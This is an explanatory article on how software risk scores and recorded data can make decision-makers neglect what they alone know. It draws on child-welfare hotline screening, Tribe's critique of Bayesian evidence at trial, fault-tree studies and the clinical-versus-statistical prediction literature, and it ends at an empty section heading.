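# How recorded factors crowd out unrecorded ones in AI-assisted decisions

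## Recorded and unrecorded factors in a decision

Decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, score, recommendation or answer while the person makes the final decision. Judges, doctors, lenders and social workers use it, and so does someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer. The software can only use the information people give it. The person deciding often knows more, such as a remark a patient made at the door or how an applicant hesitated over a question about debts. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have reached quite different answers about what happens to that extra knowledge once the person sees a score.

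One of the best-studied examples is the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone such as a teacher or relative calls to report a family, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate. Screeners have had a statistical model to help them since August 2016, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which is also the model's name. The model uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the children and adults in the report, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how the model condenses these data into a single score. The score runs from 1 to 20, and a high score means a high estimated risk that the child will later go into foster care.

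The screener also hears the call itself. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four of their supervisors. In one case they report, the score was low, but the caller mentioned a relative who was visiting the child, and the details worried the workers enough to send an investigator. The model's inputs did not show that the relative was there. Staff make more than 80 intake decisions a day, according to Allegheny County's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), so nobody can spend long working out how to combine what the caller said with the score.

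### Outcome, inputs and everything else

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, describe this situation with three letters. Y is the outcome, here a later placement in foster care. X is the recorded factors, meaning all the relevant factors among the system's inputs. Z is the unrecorded factors (Holstein and colleagues call them "unobservables"), which are also relevant to Y but are not among the inputs. The system estimates Y from X alone, so it supplies something like P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the recorded factors. The person gets that estimate and also perceives some of Z. This visible part of Z, labeled V here, is the person's private information. A person who could combine everything perfectly would judge by P(Y | X, V).

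The notation simplifies real cases. The screener can look up most of X but cannot digest hundreds of entries during a shift, so in practice the screener compares a one-number summary of X with a raw, vivid V. Many screeners also don't know exactly what X includes, so they can't tell whether the score already covers what the caller has just said, and may count it twice or leave it out.

The missing factors can also distort the system's estimate from X. A county learns what an investigation would find only if someone decides to investigate, so the model is trained on cases that earlier screeners chose, partly because of what they heard on the phone. Statisticians have corrections for this "selective labels" problem, but Holstein and colleagues point out that these assume the screeners had no relevant information beyond the model's inputs, which is plainly false at a hotline.

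A separate problem arises when the model predicts a different outcome (Y) from the one the decision-maker cares about. Allegheny's screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now, but the model predicts events over two years. A worker who complains that the score misses the point may mean that it leaves out a factor or that it predicts a different outcome from the one they need to judge.

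### Why a factor goes unrecorded

Some factors are recorded in files that the system doesn't use. Holstein and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses EEG signals (the brain's electrical activity) to predict whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest, while the physician also has other recorded test results. In child welfare, Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared scores from a widely adopted risk checklist with the casenotes of the caseworkers who filled it in, and found that the scores did not match the family risk described in the notes. An algorithm built on the checklist would miss any factor recorded only in the notes.

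Other factors would fit easily on a form, but no form includes them. The Allegheny model counts the parents and alleged perpetrators in a report without considering their relationship to the child. One screener gave the example of a father who last saw his 15-year-old son when the boy was 3. He can raise the score just as a father who lives in the house would. A tick-box could fix this, if someone judged it worth the screeners' time.

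Another kind of unrecorded factor is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a screener may hear something odd in a caller's voice, or a teacher may see from the way a pupil is sitting that the pupil has given up. A tick-box for "sounded odd" would capture little of what the screener heard. Holstein and colleagues suggest that models lack such perceptions partly because they are hard to put into structured data.

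Factors can move between X and Z in either direction. In 2018 Allegheny added the type of allegation to its model because workers had asked for it, which moved a coarse version of what the caller alleged into X. In November of that year it removed public welfare records, which moved welfare history into Z.

Language models have since greatly expanded what can count as a recorded factor. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a Canadian agency whose caseworkers write down discussions, services and observations about each family, the sort of free text that older scoring tools could not use. In *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a small language model read casenotes like these and classified whether they documented progress toward a family's goals. Other systems in 2026 take in speech and images, so even a caller's tone of voice could become an input.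 But a model that reads notes gets only what the caseworker chose to write, and if its output is a label, any detail that doesn't affect the label is lost. With a chatbot, the recorded factors (X) vary even more, because they include whatever the user happened to type.

### How a factor loses its influence

Crowding out occurs when the presence of recorded factors causes people to give less weight to unrecorded ones or to search for them less. A screener who ignores a caller's tone today may have ignored it before 2016 too, in which case the score did not crowd it out. To show crowding out, a researcher has to compare decisions made with the recorded information to decisions made without it.

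Recorded factors can crowd out unrecorded ones at several points in a decision, starting with the search for information. An Allegheny supervisor who finds a report too thin can send it back and have the screener call the caller again. If a score makes a thin report look complete, the supervisor may not ask for that second call, and nobody will know what it would have revealed.

A person may also notice the factor but give it too little weight. Psychologists often measure a related quantity, weight on advice, which is how far a person's final judgment moves from their first judgment toward the system's. Someone who first puts a family at 6, sees a score of 16 and settles on 11 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. A high weight doesn't by itself prove crowding out, because the advice may be good enough to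 justify it. The test is whether the person's private information still counts for as much as it should.

A factor can also survive both of these steps and still be left out of the decision because the person can't defend it to a superior or an auditor. In Allegheny, a supervisor who wants to close a case that scored 18 or more must override the system's recommendation and give a written reason. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings to review how often they overrode the system. Some admitted that they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgment. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool", one explained. That worker gave the private information its proper weight, but it didn't affect the decision. A laboratory experiment would miss this effect if its participants didn't have to answer to a superior.

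Recorded factors do not always crowd out unrecorded ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and criticised the algorithm for lacking context. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial in another US county, found signs that a score had drawn workers' attention to information outside it.

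### Legibility, quantification bias and the streetlight effect

Legibility is the degree to which a situation has been put into a standard form that a distant office or a machine can read. The political scientist James Scott popularized the term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments imposed surnames, maps and standard measures to tax and administer people they would never meet. At the hotline, a story told over the phone becomes legible when the screener picks "Parent/Child Conflict" or "No/Inadequate Home" from a list. The county can then count it and feed it to a model. Screeners said they learned little from "Parent/Child Conflict" in particular without context, because not every family quarrel is cause for alarm.

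Quantification bias means giving a factor more weight because it is expressed as a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, call it "quantification fixation" and tested for it in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels, one better rated but more expensive. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the other half saw the reverse. Of those who saw numerical ratings, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to ease of comparison, since people can see at once which number is bigger and by how much, and the effect shrank when the numbers were made harder to process. They also tested whether people took a number as a hint that the factor was important, and found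 no evidence that they did. A hotline worker who sees a score of 17 beside "the caller sounded frightened" faces much the same form of comparison, but applying the result there is an inference, because the hotel experiment involved no advice from software and showed participants both factors.

The streetlight effect is searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke. The earliest printed version known to O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924. In it, a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square tells a policeman that he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue, but that the light is better here. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) to warn social scientists about "the principle of the drunkard's search", and Kaplan (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*,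 retold it when looking back on the book. The journalist David Freedman used "streetlight effect" as his own term. His example, in Freedman (2010), *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, is a class of heart drugs that doctors adopted in the 1980s because they steadied the heartbeat, which is easy to measure. It took about a decade to notice that the drugs were also killing about 56,000 patients a year.

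Economists have recently put the joke to the test. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory game in which groups of players searched for the best of five projects of unknown value. When the experimenters revealed a project of middling value in advance, the groups earned 5% less than with no information, and their chance of finding the best outcome fell by 56%. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. So an option that looked good enough stopped the search. Each player bears the cost of their own exploring while everyone shares the findings, so each does well to take the known project, and the group learns less. A person screening alone with a score has no such incentive, so evidence that scores cut short one person's search has to come from elsewhere.

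### When neglect does harm

Neglecting a factor is harmful only if it carries information that X doesn't. Suppose that 40 in every 100 families with a score of 19 would have a child placed in foster care. On a quarter of the calls about these families, the screener suspects that one parent is repeatedly reporting the other in retaliation during a custody fight. (Screeners do describe such calls, and since the model treats past referrals as a sign of risk, each new one can raise the score.) If the screener's suspicions are well founded, the true rate might be 10 in 100 for the suspicious calls and 50 in 100 for the rest, which still averages 40. A screener who ignores the suspicion in favor of the score then treats two very different groups alike. But if the rate is 40 in 100 for both groups, P(Y | X, V) equals P(Y | X), so the suspicion is uninformative and acting on it only adds error.

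Private information can also be genuine but redundant, as when a caller says the police are always at the house and the arrests are already in the data. Or it can make no difference to the decision, if the county would investigate at a risk of 10 in 100 anyway. Some of a person's impressions are prejudice. A screener hears a caller's accent as well as their hesitation, and a score improves the decision when it crowds out the accent.

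### Four positions

Much of the disagreement is about how often each of these situations arises. One view is that partial measurement distorts judgment, because people give too little weight to the factors without numbers, even when the numbers are accurate. A second view favors relying on recorded factors, on the grounds that people combine information badly and see exceptions everywhere. Its defenders accept the broken-leg case, in which a rare, decisive fact outside a formula's inputs justifies overriding it, as when a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight but that person broke a leg this morning. They reply that most overrides are not like this. A third view, with much of its evidence from child welfare, is that people know things the system has no record of and often use that knowledge well. A fourth is that recording loses or changes what people know, so adding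 more fields to the form would not solve the problem. The first, third and fourth views are compatible.

Experiments could test whether advice makes people give less weight to what only they know, and whether it makes them stop looking for more information. Designers might help through feature disclosure, or telling users which factors the system takes into account. But when Holstein and colleagues prompted people to think about what a house-price model left out, the prompts changed how people combined the information without making them more accurate. If disclosure isn't enough, organisations have to find another way to give unrecorded judgment the weight it deserves without giving every hunch the same weight.

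## The case that partial measurement distorts judgment

People who think that partial measurement distorts judgment argue that adding an accurate measurement can make a decision worse, even though the person deciding still knows everything they knew before. In their view, the person may neglect factors without numbers, which can harm the decision more than the new number helps it. So people could decide worse with half the factors measured than with none, even if measuring all of them would be best.

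In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe argued that partial measurement distorts the judgment of juries. He was replying to writers who wanted to bring probability theory into trials, and he had a recent example of this going badly. Witnesses to a robbery in California had described a white woman with a blond ponytail and a Black man with a beard and mustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume a probability for each feature, such as one in ten for the ponytail. Multiplying these gave a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would match. The jury convicted the couple. In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because the prosecutor had no evidence for the probabilities and the features were not independent of each other.

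The court also thought that jurors would be tempted to give the prosecutor's number too much weight, a concern that would hold even if the arithmetic had been right. Nobody could put a number on the chance that the witnesses were mistaken or lying, or that the robbers had worn disguises, which are risks jurors usually weigh for themselves.

### The palm print on the knife

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed a more careful method. Each juror would first estimate the probability of guilt from the ordinary evidence. An expert witness would then show the jury a table, and each juror would read off how far the statistical evidence should move that estimate. The table came from Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating the probability of a claim given new evidence.

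In their example, a murdered woman's body is found in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and he had hit her on other occasions. The knife that killed her has a palm print like his, of a kind that occurs in no more than one case in a thousand.

Let K be the claim that the boyfriend killed her with the knife, and E the discovery of the matching print. Bayes' theorem is then:

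P(K | E) = P(E | K) × P(K) / [P(E | K) × P(K) + P(E | not-K) × P(not-K)]

Suppose that, before hearing about the print, a juror puts the chance of K at 25%. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that the killer would certainly leave a print, so P(E | K) is 1. They also assumed that a matching print could only be a coincidence if the boyfriend was innocent, so P(E | not-K) is 0.001. The juror should now be almost certain:

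0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997

Tribe pointed out what this leaves out. A murderer may wear gloves or wipe the handle afterwards, and even an untouched print may be too distorted to match. Call the chance of no matching print g. An innocent man's print may also be on the knife because it is his knife, and the real killer wore gloves and planted it. Call the chance of that F. P(E | K) then becomes 1 − g, and P(E | not-K) becomes roughly 0.001 + F. If g and F are both 10%, the result is very different:

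(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75

The chance that the boyfriend did not do it has gone from about 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4. Nearly all of that change comes from the possible frame-up, as Tribe's formula shows when other values go into it:

| How common the print is | Killer leaves no matching print (g) | Frame-up, if he is innocent (F) | Probability that he killed her |
|---|---|---|---|
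| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.997 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 0.997 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.965 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0.748 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 10% | 0.750 |

A 10% chance of a frame-up is probably too high for most murders. But even at 1%, the chance that he is innocent is about 12 times what the jury would read off Finkelstein and Fairley's table. In the last row, where the print is a thousand times rarer, the right answer hardly changes, because a frame-up is so much more likely than a coincidence. Finkelstein and Fairley's figure rises from 0.997 to 0.999997, so measuring the recorded factor better would make the jury more confident without making it more accurate.

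Tribe called this the "dwarfing of soft variables", and summarized the general pattern as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He found it telling that Finkelstein and Fairley allowed, elsewhere in their article, for the fact that one palm can leave prints that look different, which a statistician can estimate, but not for gloves or frame-ups, which are much harder to estimate. He doubted that a jury would notice the possibility of a frame-up if two specialists could miss it, even with opposing lawyers to help.

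Finkelstein and Fairley's failure to consider a frame-up is weak evidence about psychology. They had said that they were simplifying when they assumed that the killer would leave a print, and they may have left out the frame-up for the same reason. Tribe also did not show that jurors judge well without the table. When Finkelstein and Fairley informally surveyed some people, most gave lower probabilities than Bayes' theorem would have produced, so people may give statistics too little weight when they have no help.

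Tribe thought that partial quantification "may well" produce more mistakes than none, citing the theory of the second best from economics. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had shown in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily improve the outcome. In the murder case, nobody can measure F, so measuring the print's frequency precisely does not guarantee a better verdict. The theorem establishes only that partial measurement can do harm, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

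Tribe also expected numbers to change which question a jury asks. Murder requires intent, and the 0.997 figure has no bearing on whether the boyfriend meant to kill. A judge can remind the jurors of this, but Tribe predicted that their attention would soon return to the number.

Tribe makes two concessions in his footnotes that matter for decision support. When Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, remarked that mathematics is very useful for showing where such an error comes from and how large it is, Tribe agreed and said he objected only to the formal use of mathematics at trial. The table above is an example of that usefulness, since finding the exact error in 0.997 required writing down g and F. Tribe also allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time could learn to overcome the tendency. Hotline screeners and loan officers, who use the same tool every working day, have more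 chance to learn its gaps than jurors who decide one case, provided that someone tells them how their cases turned out.

### The car that will not start

In 1978, three psychologists tested whether people lose sight of what a model leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints their work. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, and engineers use it to judge how likely a complex system is to fail. The tree in these experiments showed reasons why a car might not start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism, and the seventh was "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

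Some participants saw the whole tree, while others saw a pruned tree with no branches for the starting system, the ignition system or mischief. Cars still fail for those reasons, so anyone using the pruned tree should have moved these cases to "all other problems". Lay people who saw the whole tree put about 8 cars in 100 under that heading, or about 47 once their estimates for the three missing branches are added. Those who saw the pruned tree put only about 14 there and spread the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which still had branches.

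Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about 22 cars under "all other problems", when by the same reckoning they should have put about 44. They repaired ignition systems for a living, yet because the diagram didn't mention ignition, they failed to use about half of what they knew.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. On a form or dashboard, three fields about criminal history and one about housing may make criminal history seem more important, even if the designer split it up only for convenience.

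In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people don't notice the omission. The first is availability. People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause missing from the page comes to mind less easily. The second is ambiguity about where causes belong. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor may file it under "battery" instead of "all other problems". The third is credibility. People may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes.

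The last explanation would make the mistake fairly sensible, because a tree drawn by a competent engineer is some evidence about what matters. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately recorded which causes people came up with and how they sorted them. They concluded that biased availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity could add to it. If they are right, telling people that a list is incomplete would not be enough, because they would still have to think of the missing items themselves. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the domain were less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

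This result carries over only partly to decisions about a particular case. The participants were estimating frequencies for 100 imaginary cars. A mechanic working on a real car can hear the starter click, which is a reminder of the starting system even if the diagram omits it. The worry applies more to factors that a person would have to think of unprompted, such as a question that a screener could have asked a caller but didn't.

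### When only one factor has a number

Pruning a branch hides a factor, whereas Chang and colleagues showed every factor and changed only the format, as in the hotel experiment. Another of their experiments is closer to Tribe's claim because it compares partial measurement with both alternatives.

In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other was more likely to stay with the company. When participants saw all the likelihoods as percentages, 27.9% chose the engineer with the better prospects of advancement, compared with 32.7% when they saw them all in words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That share rose to 44.2% when only advancement was in numbers and fell to 21.8% when only retention was. The instructions gave the percentage each phrase stood for ("almost certain" meant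 95%, for example), so the words were not vague.

People made much the same choice when every factor was given in numbers as when none was, but a different choice when only one was. Their preferences therefore depended on the format of the information, which had nothing to do with the engineers. This doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, since nobody can say which engineer deserved the promotion.

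In one hiring experiment, each of 1,000 participants hired one of two online workers and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. Participants saw how both candidates had done at a math game and at a game about judging angles, with one score shown as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. The math score was the better predictor of trivia performance. When the math score was shown as a number, 66.5% of participants hired the candidate who was better at math, compared with 54.5% when the angles score was shown as a number. Participants who saw the angles score as a number also earned about 6% less.

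The loss is real but small, and the same experiment can support the opposite case. When the more informative score was shown as a number, people's bias toward numbers helped them. A county or a bank that measures the most predictive factors first might gain from the same bias. No group saw both scores as bars, so we can't know from this experiment whether the people who did worse would have done better without numbers.

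The finding looks solid. Chang and colleagues preregistered all 21 experiments, recording their predictions and methods of analysis before collecting data. Twenty showed the effect, and the exception tested whether people read a number as a sign of importance. The effect persisted when numbers came as ranges and when people had to wait ten seconds before choosing. The evidence was weaker outside the survey setting. The researchers sought 1,000 people through Facebook and Instagram ads to vote on a $1,000 donation but got 236, and the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

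Attempts to remove the effect were more successful. In one experiment, 2,000 people chose between two proposals for a new park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. When the scores were simple, such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park if benefits were given as numbers, compared with 75.0% if efficiency was. When the same scores were written awkwardly, such as 51/68, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4% respectively, so giving a factor as a number no longer favored it. This fits the ease-of-comparison explanation.

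People who felt less comfortable with numbers were also less susceptible, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. A training course that only made staff more confident with statistics might therefore make them slightly more susceptible, although the experiments did not test one. Showing the score as a fraction out of 68 is hardly a practical remedy for a hotline either, because it would also make the score harder to use when it deserves attention.

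### When a risk score competes with other aims

None of these numbers came from decision support, but a risk score does, and it can affect a decision in two ways. It can change the person's estimate of the risk, which is its purpose. It can also change how much weight the person gives that risk relative to everything else they are supposed to consider, such as a defendant's liberty before trial or a poor family's need for a loan. Those considerations are unrecorded factors too, because a model that predicts risk has no inputs for them. Researchers who only compare decisions with and without a score can't tell which change took place.

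Green and Chen (2021) separated them in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They asked 2,140 lay people to consider either criminal defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home improvement loans. About half saw only a short profile of each person, and the other half also saw a model's estimate of the risk as a percentage. The model was about as accurate as tools in real use. Within each half, roughly a quarter of the participants estimated the risk themselves, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan.

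Green and Chen had one group estimate risk and another make the decisions, because being asked about risk could itself have made people pay more attention to it. They treated the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the people deciding had perceived. This let them test whether the same perceived risk led to the same decision with and without the score.

In the loan setting, seeing the score lowered people's estimates of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% on average and made those estimates more accurate. Yet the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference within chance. In Green and Chen's simulations, it would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates. People who saw the score seem to have become more averse to risk, which offset the effect of their lower estimates. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant had an 8.7% chance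 of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

In the detention decisions, by contrast, the score made people respond more sharply to differences in risk, so they detained fewer of the defendants they saw as low-risk and more of those they saw as high-risk. In the simulations, this lowered detention overall, but by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and only 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 points to 7.5. Green and Chen don't know why the results differed between the two settings. They suggest that people already consider risk when deciding on detention, but that in lending they began to consider it only when they saw the score.

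Participants who had seen the score gave risk more weight in their decisions than those who hadn't, but they didn't seem to notice. They even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. If real officials respond the same way, asking them whether a tool has changed their priorities will not reveal much.

The method has a weak point in the loan setting. Green and Chen had to assume that the people making decisions saw the same risks as the people estimating them, who earned a bonus for accuracy and had more reason to study the score. If the people making decisions had mostly ignored the score, rejections would have stayed about the same while the estimates fell, which would look just like an increase in risk aversion.

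A simpler comparison, which does not depend on that assumption, counts a decision as correct if it approved an applicant who would repay or refused one who would default. By that measure, people without the score were right 72.2% of the time and people with it 70.5%. Those with the score also rejected more of the applicants who would have repaid. They had more accurate information and made slightly worse decisions, which is about as close as any of the evidence comes to showing that partial measurement is worse than none. For defendants, the same measure improved from 56.7% without the score to 58.4% with it. Green and Chen warn against judging such decisions as if they were only predictions, but refusing a loan to a poor applicant who would repay it serves neither the lender nor the policy.

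Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran a related experiment on judges, which Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describes. According to Green and Chen, 340 judges passed sentence in simulated cases, and a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The score evidently influenced the judges despite their professional experience. But they may only have revised their estimates of the risk, which the experiment didn't measure separately.

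### No adviser and no right answer

The obvious objection to this evidence is that most of it has little to do with advice. The mechanics had a diagram, the people choosing hotels had a listing, and Tribe used a thought experiment. Many of the tasks also had no correct answer, so if someone prefers the cheaper hotel when the prices are in numbers, nobody can show that the choice was a mistake.

The lack of a correct answer is the easier problem to deal with. If the same facts lead to different choices depending on which are expressed as numbers, the format has an influence that nobody has justified. Officials decide what goes into a model mostly by what data they have. They don't usually intend this to settle how much each factor should matter, and it would be strange if it did. The fault tree does have a standard of correctness, since people should give the missing causes about the same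 total whether or not the diagram lists them. The hiring experiment also had a standard, which was measured in money.

The lack of an adviser is a harder problem to solve. People might defer more to a software score than to a bare number on a page, or they might distrust it and rely on their own impressions. Only experiments on how people weigh AI advice can settle which they do. Green and Chen did use a software score, but their participants had no private information, because everything they could learn about a defendant was on the screen.

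The claim "worse than none" also requires a comparison with how people decide without numbers. Unaided judgment has its own faults, and the long record of comparisons between statistical formulas and experts suggests that those faults are often serious. A score that makes people neglect a frightened voice on the phone may still be worth having if it corrects a larger error elsewhere. Tribe's example is persuasive because he was free to choose an unmeasured factor a hundred times more likely than the coincidence that Finkelstein and Fairley had measured.

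## The case for relying on recorded factors

Researchers have compared statistical formulas with expert judgment for most of a century, and the experts have rarely been more accurate. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, made the comparison famous in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Anyone who predicts whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend must collect facts and then combine them. In clinical prediction, a person combines them by thinking about the case, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

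By 1996 William Grove and Meehl had collected 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were more accurate in eight. Grove and four colleagues pooled the results in a meta-analysis in 2000 and found that the formulas had a modest average advantage of about 10%. Even when the two methods are equally accurate, there is a reason to prefer the formula, because experts cost more and take longer.

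Drawing on this record, the philosophers Bishop and Trout argue in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) that when a formula and an expert have the same evidence, the formula's predictions about people are at least as reliable and usually more so. This rule seems not to cover a hotline screener, who has heard the call and so has evidence the model lacks. But Grove and Meehl included many studies in which the experts knew more than the formula, and the extra knowledge seldom put them ahead. The 2000 meta-analysis found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material. Still, Grove and Meehl thought extra information partly explained the experts' eight wins.

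### Why crude formulas do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can predict better than people even if it doesn't weight the facts in the best way. He compared people's predictions with those of several formulas that add up the same facts but weight them differently. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means a useless prediction and 1 a perfect one.

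| What people predicted | People | Model of each person | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

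The strangest results are in the "model of each person" column. To build such a model, a researcher works out how much weight a person usually gives each fact, then applies those same weights to every case. The model contains only the person's own habits, yet it beat the person in all four rows. This suggests that most of the person's departures from those habits were probably noise. Had they been responses to something special about a case, removing them should have made the predictions worse. An admissions tutor, for example, might forgive poor grades in one applicant and hold them against the next, depending on who came before or how late in the day it was.

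Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tried random weights, ensuring only that each fact counted in the right direction. These did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better. Exact weights matter little because different weightings tend to produce similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to know which facts to look at and then how to add them.

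Knowing what to look at is a human skill, as Dawes fully acknowledged. In Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded what they saw, and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors had noticed the right features but lost the information when they combined them into an overall rating.

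On this account, a screener's impression of a caller could be valuable, but it would be best used as a rating on a form, with a fixed weight. Dawes objected to people adding such impressions at the end by feel, not to human perception in general. His position assumes that someone can turn the impression into a rating without losing what made it useful.

Dawes checked whether averages were hiding a few outstanding experts. Of 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five beat the equal-weights formula and none beat the fitted one. In another study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios they had requested. They were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities would have been right 80% of the time, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

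These people all worked from the same sheet of facts, so none of them had private information. The table is good evidence that people combine facts badly, but it can't show what happens when a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl saw this gap himself and invented the broken-leg case, in which a cinema-goer is injured, to describe it. The formula in his example doesn't include broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in its data had one. More data of the same kind might not help much, since broken legs would still be rare.

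Meehl and his followers thought that few real overrides resemble this one, in which anyone can check whether the leg is broken and everyone knows from experience how a broken leg affects an evening out, without needing a theory of the cinema-goer's personality. A clinician who thinks that a patient's cheerfulness hides despair, and that the patient will therefore relapse, is making two inferences, either of which could be wrong.

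Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases. In 20 of them, a decisive fact outside its inputs makes it wrong. In the other 980 it is right 75% of the time, which gives 735 correct answers. The person using it notices all 20 exceptions but also mistakes 160 ordinary cases for exceptions. The formula was right in 120 of those 160, so reversing all 160 predictions loses 120 correct answers and gains 40.

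| Which predictions the person reverses | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 735 |
| The 20 real exceptions only | 755 |
| The 20 real exceptions and 40 false ones | 735 |
| The 20 real exceptions and 160 false ones | 675 |

Perfect overriding raises accuracy by two percentage points, while free overriding lowers it by six, even though this person catches every real exception. The person breaks even at two false exceptions for each real one. A more accurate formula leaves room for fewer false exceptions. If it were right in 90% of the ordinary cases, the 20 real exceptions would make up for only 25 false ones. More generally, reversing yes-or-no predictions raises accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases reversed.

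The example treats all mistakes as equally bad. A county might reasonably accept ten needless investigations to avoid missing one child in danger. Its screeners should then override low scores quite freely, but that reasoning doesn't justify overriding high scores on a hunch.

Dawes partly blamed memory for people seeing eight false exceptions for each real one. People remember the student who did brilliantly despite a poor test score and forget the many who did about as well as the score suggested. They can also make a hunch come true by acting on it. A waiter who decides that a table will tip badly gives it worse service, gets a small tip, and feels like a good judge of customers.

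People also easily find explanations for random events. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, retell a story about US Treasury bonds on the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported. The price rose, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason. Half an hour later the price fell, and Bloomberg gave the same reason. A sales manager can nearly always find a reason for last month's dip in sales, even if the dip was random.

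A 1984 experiment by Dano Leli and Susan Filskov came close to a direct test of decision support. Clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to judge which patients had a progressive brain disorder. A formula was right in 83% of cases. Without it, experienced clinicians were right in 58% and inexperienced ones in 63%. When the clinicians could see the formula's answer, these figures rose to 75% and 68%, but both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

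### Interviews with random answers

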